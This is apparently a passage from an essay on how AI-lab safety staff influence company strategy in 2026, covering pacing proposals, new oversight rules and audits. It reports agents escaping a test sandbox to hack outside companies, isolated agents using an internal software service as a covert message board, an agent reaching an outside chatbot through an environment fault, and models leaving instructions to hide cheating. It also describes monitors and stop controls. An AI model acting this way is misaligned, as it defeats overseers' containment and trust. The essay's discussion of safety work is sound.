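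Altman's response shows how hard it is to separate the letter's influence from that of events. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's statement in response to the letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, committed the company to very little for now. In it, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led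 work on ways of doing so.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

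Anthropic has already slowed itself a little. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay, and the commentator Michael Parekh wrote in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) that the company is following a 14-day version of the speed limit. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei would like the law to require. The difference fits the argument of the July letter, since a company that waits three months alone gives its rivals that time to catch up.

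A waiting period changes strategy, because it alters the company's plan and not just one role. The change is small so far, and the person who announced it had the authority to make it. It is not publicly known whether anyone on Anthropic's safety staff first proposed it. Joe Carlsmith joined wanting governments and companies to hold back, and about a year later his chief executive campaigned for something similar, but nothing published connects the two. Amodei recalls in his essay that he himself once faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". A newcomer has much less persuading to do when the chief executive already shares their doubts than at a company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary.

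Congress may be hard to persuade. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. If they became law, they would change the purpose of some safety jobs more thoroughly than any newcomer could. A company could not change the purpose of an evaluator whom the law placed there. An evaluator who had spent years asking for the power to stop dangerous training might also see that power go to the government.

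### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI's changes are easier to examine because the company has published a lot about them. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), describes them in detail. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated by using an internal service for supplying software components as a message board. The same service gave them a route to the internet and to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

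On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also put its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. The rules divide a model's life into three stages (research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public) and require a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

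During research, OpenAI now relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. One agent had already found a way out on 20 September. While working on a search task, it exploited a fault in the training environment's address system to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

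The second stage carries risks because once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily monitors can catch it if it does. Cheating, for instance, is easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

| Change in 2026 | What is different | Type |
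|---|---|---|
| Training offline, with a 35-second stop | How staff contain a model | Methods |
| Review before employees use a model | Safety results now bear on internal use as well as release | Mostly methods |
| Safety documentation before training continues | Staff would have to show that going on is safe | Purpose, if OpenAI enforces it |
| Pauses in August and September | When the company trains its models | Strategy, temporarily |

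The review before internal use helps evaluators who worry that a company will use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, because their findings reach a decision earlier. But it doesn't give evaluators a vote, and the people who decide seem to be much the same as before. As under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage and a board committee oversees them.

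Requiring safety documentation could change the work of safety staff more. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. Training usually continues unless somebody finds a problem, but with a safety case it would continue only if somebody could show that this was acceptable. Staff who used to look for problems would have to establish safety, or judge whether colleagues had done so.

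That would be a new purpose, but a skeptic might not welcome it. If safety staff write the case themselves, a manager on a deadline may come to see the staff's job as getting training approved. A separate group that looks for flaws in the case could more easily say no. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and has not finished the framework for them, so it may be some time before anyone can tell how the job has changed.

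### Staff or incident?

OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the changes to two events: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Lehane likewise credits "the recent jump in capabilities" for OpenAI's decision to support some California bills it had not previously endorsed.

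But Lehane also cites an essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution", so at least one insider's argument seems to have had some influence. Pachocki's position as chief scientist must have helped.

An incident and a staff campaign can also both contribute to a change. Somebody had to design the new isolation, and some of OpenAI's security staff may have been asking for it before July. If so, the incident made the company more receptive to their idea, as a failed shift made teams more receptive to newcomers' ideas in Choi and Levine's air-surveillance experiment. This cannot be confirmed from the public record, because a company explaining a new rule will normally cite a well-known incident rather than earlier staff requests that managers ignored. Internal documents from before the incident would be much better evidence than statements made after it.

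Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, under one of the new rules, any OpenAI employee has been able to flag a case of a model misbehaving since September. The company has committed to publishing cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

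The six cases that OpenAI disclosed that day included models that left their future selves instructions for covering up cheating. Kai Chen, a research lead on the alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed". Chen was saying publicly, with the company's evident approval, what Leike had said as he left. A new recruit who doubts the pace may have more influence with a right to get evidence published than with a seat in meetings, since published evidence can reach governments and rival companies as well as managers. That right does not change who decides whether to train or release a model.

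### Resignations and quieter successes

Some employees have challenged their company's strategy directly. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to resist pressure to loosen such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Unlike the signatories in July, they asked their employers to turn down business.

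OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Within days, after customers, the public and staff complained, it revised the wording to rule out domestic surveillance more clearly. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned because she thought the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The employees may have helped to change the deal's terms, but they did not prevent it.

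Safety staff can sometimes bring about a change by resigning that they could not make as employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as AI became more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. When the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. The release made it easier for others to explain why they had left, but it did not change the company's safety methods or strategy.

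In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional classifiers, a method in which separate models check requests and answers against written rules about what to allow. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to extract forbidden information, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also added about 24% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Anthropic accepted drawbacks of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 with similar protections that May.

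This was content innovation with a visible result, so Sharma's resignation in February 2026 was not simply a defeat. In his public farewell, he listed putting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use among his achievements. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

Counting such cases from outside the companies gives a distorted picture. Suppose that in one year 40 safety researchers each get a new method adopted and four resign over strategy. If reporters hear about three of the resignations and one of the methods, the public sees three failures for every success, when there were actually ten successes for every failure. Some failures to change strategy also go uncounted, because a researcher who argued against a launch, lost and stayed will rarely talk about it.

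Most of the people in these episodes were also well established. Leike had been at OpenAI for more than two years before he led the Superalignment team, and Amodei co-founded the company he runs. They had reputations, access to the people in charge and good prospects elsewhere. If Leike could not get the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised, a first-year recruit should not expect to redirect the company by argument alone.

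### New teams by the end of the year

More safety jobs are coming, partly because of government action. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December, both to "monitor model safety". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the underlying accord nonbinding.

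Company leaders and officials agreed to this, and the announcement doesn't mention any request from safety staff. Companies that already have large safety teams may meet the deadline by giving existing staff another title. At other companies, some of these jobs will be newly created, like many of the jobs taken by the managers West and his colleagues studied.

The phrase "monitor model safety" doesn't specify the work's purpose, including whom it is for and what result they should get. The team might warn engineers about faults, assure the government that the company is keeping its promises, or give the board grounds to overrule the chief executive. The team's first members could not be role innovators in Schein's sense until someone had chosen a purpose for them to dispute, but they may be able to influence that choice.

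OpenAI has already tried something similar for the auditors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes bringing four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) into the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and provide for discussions with employees. Someone who doubts OpenAI's strategy could therefore study its models from inside the company while working for a nonprofit such as METR. That would give the researcher less say over OpenAI's methods than a job at OpenAI would, but also fewer reasons to adopt its view.

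An applicant for one of the internal teams should ask whether it will report to the board committee or to the executive in charge of launches. When they join also matters, because the teams are due a month before the standards. People who join at the start may help write the rules they will apply, but those who arrive in the spring will probably have to work with the existing ones.
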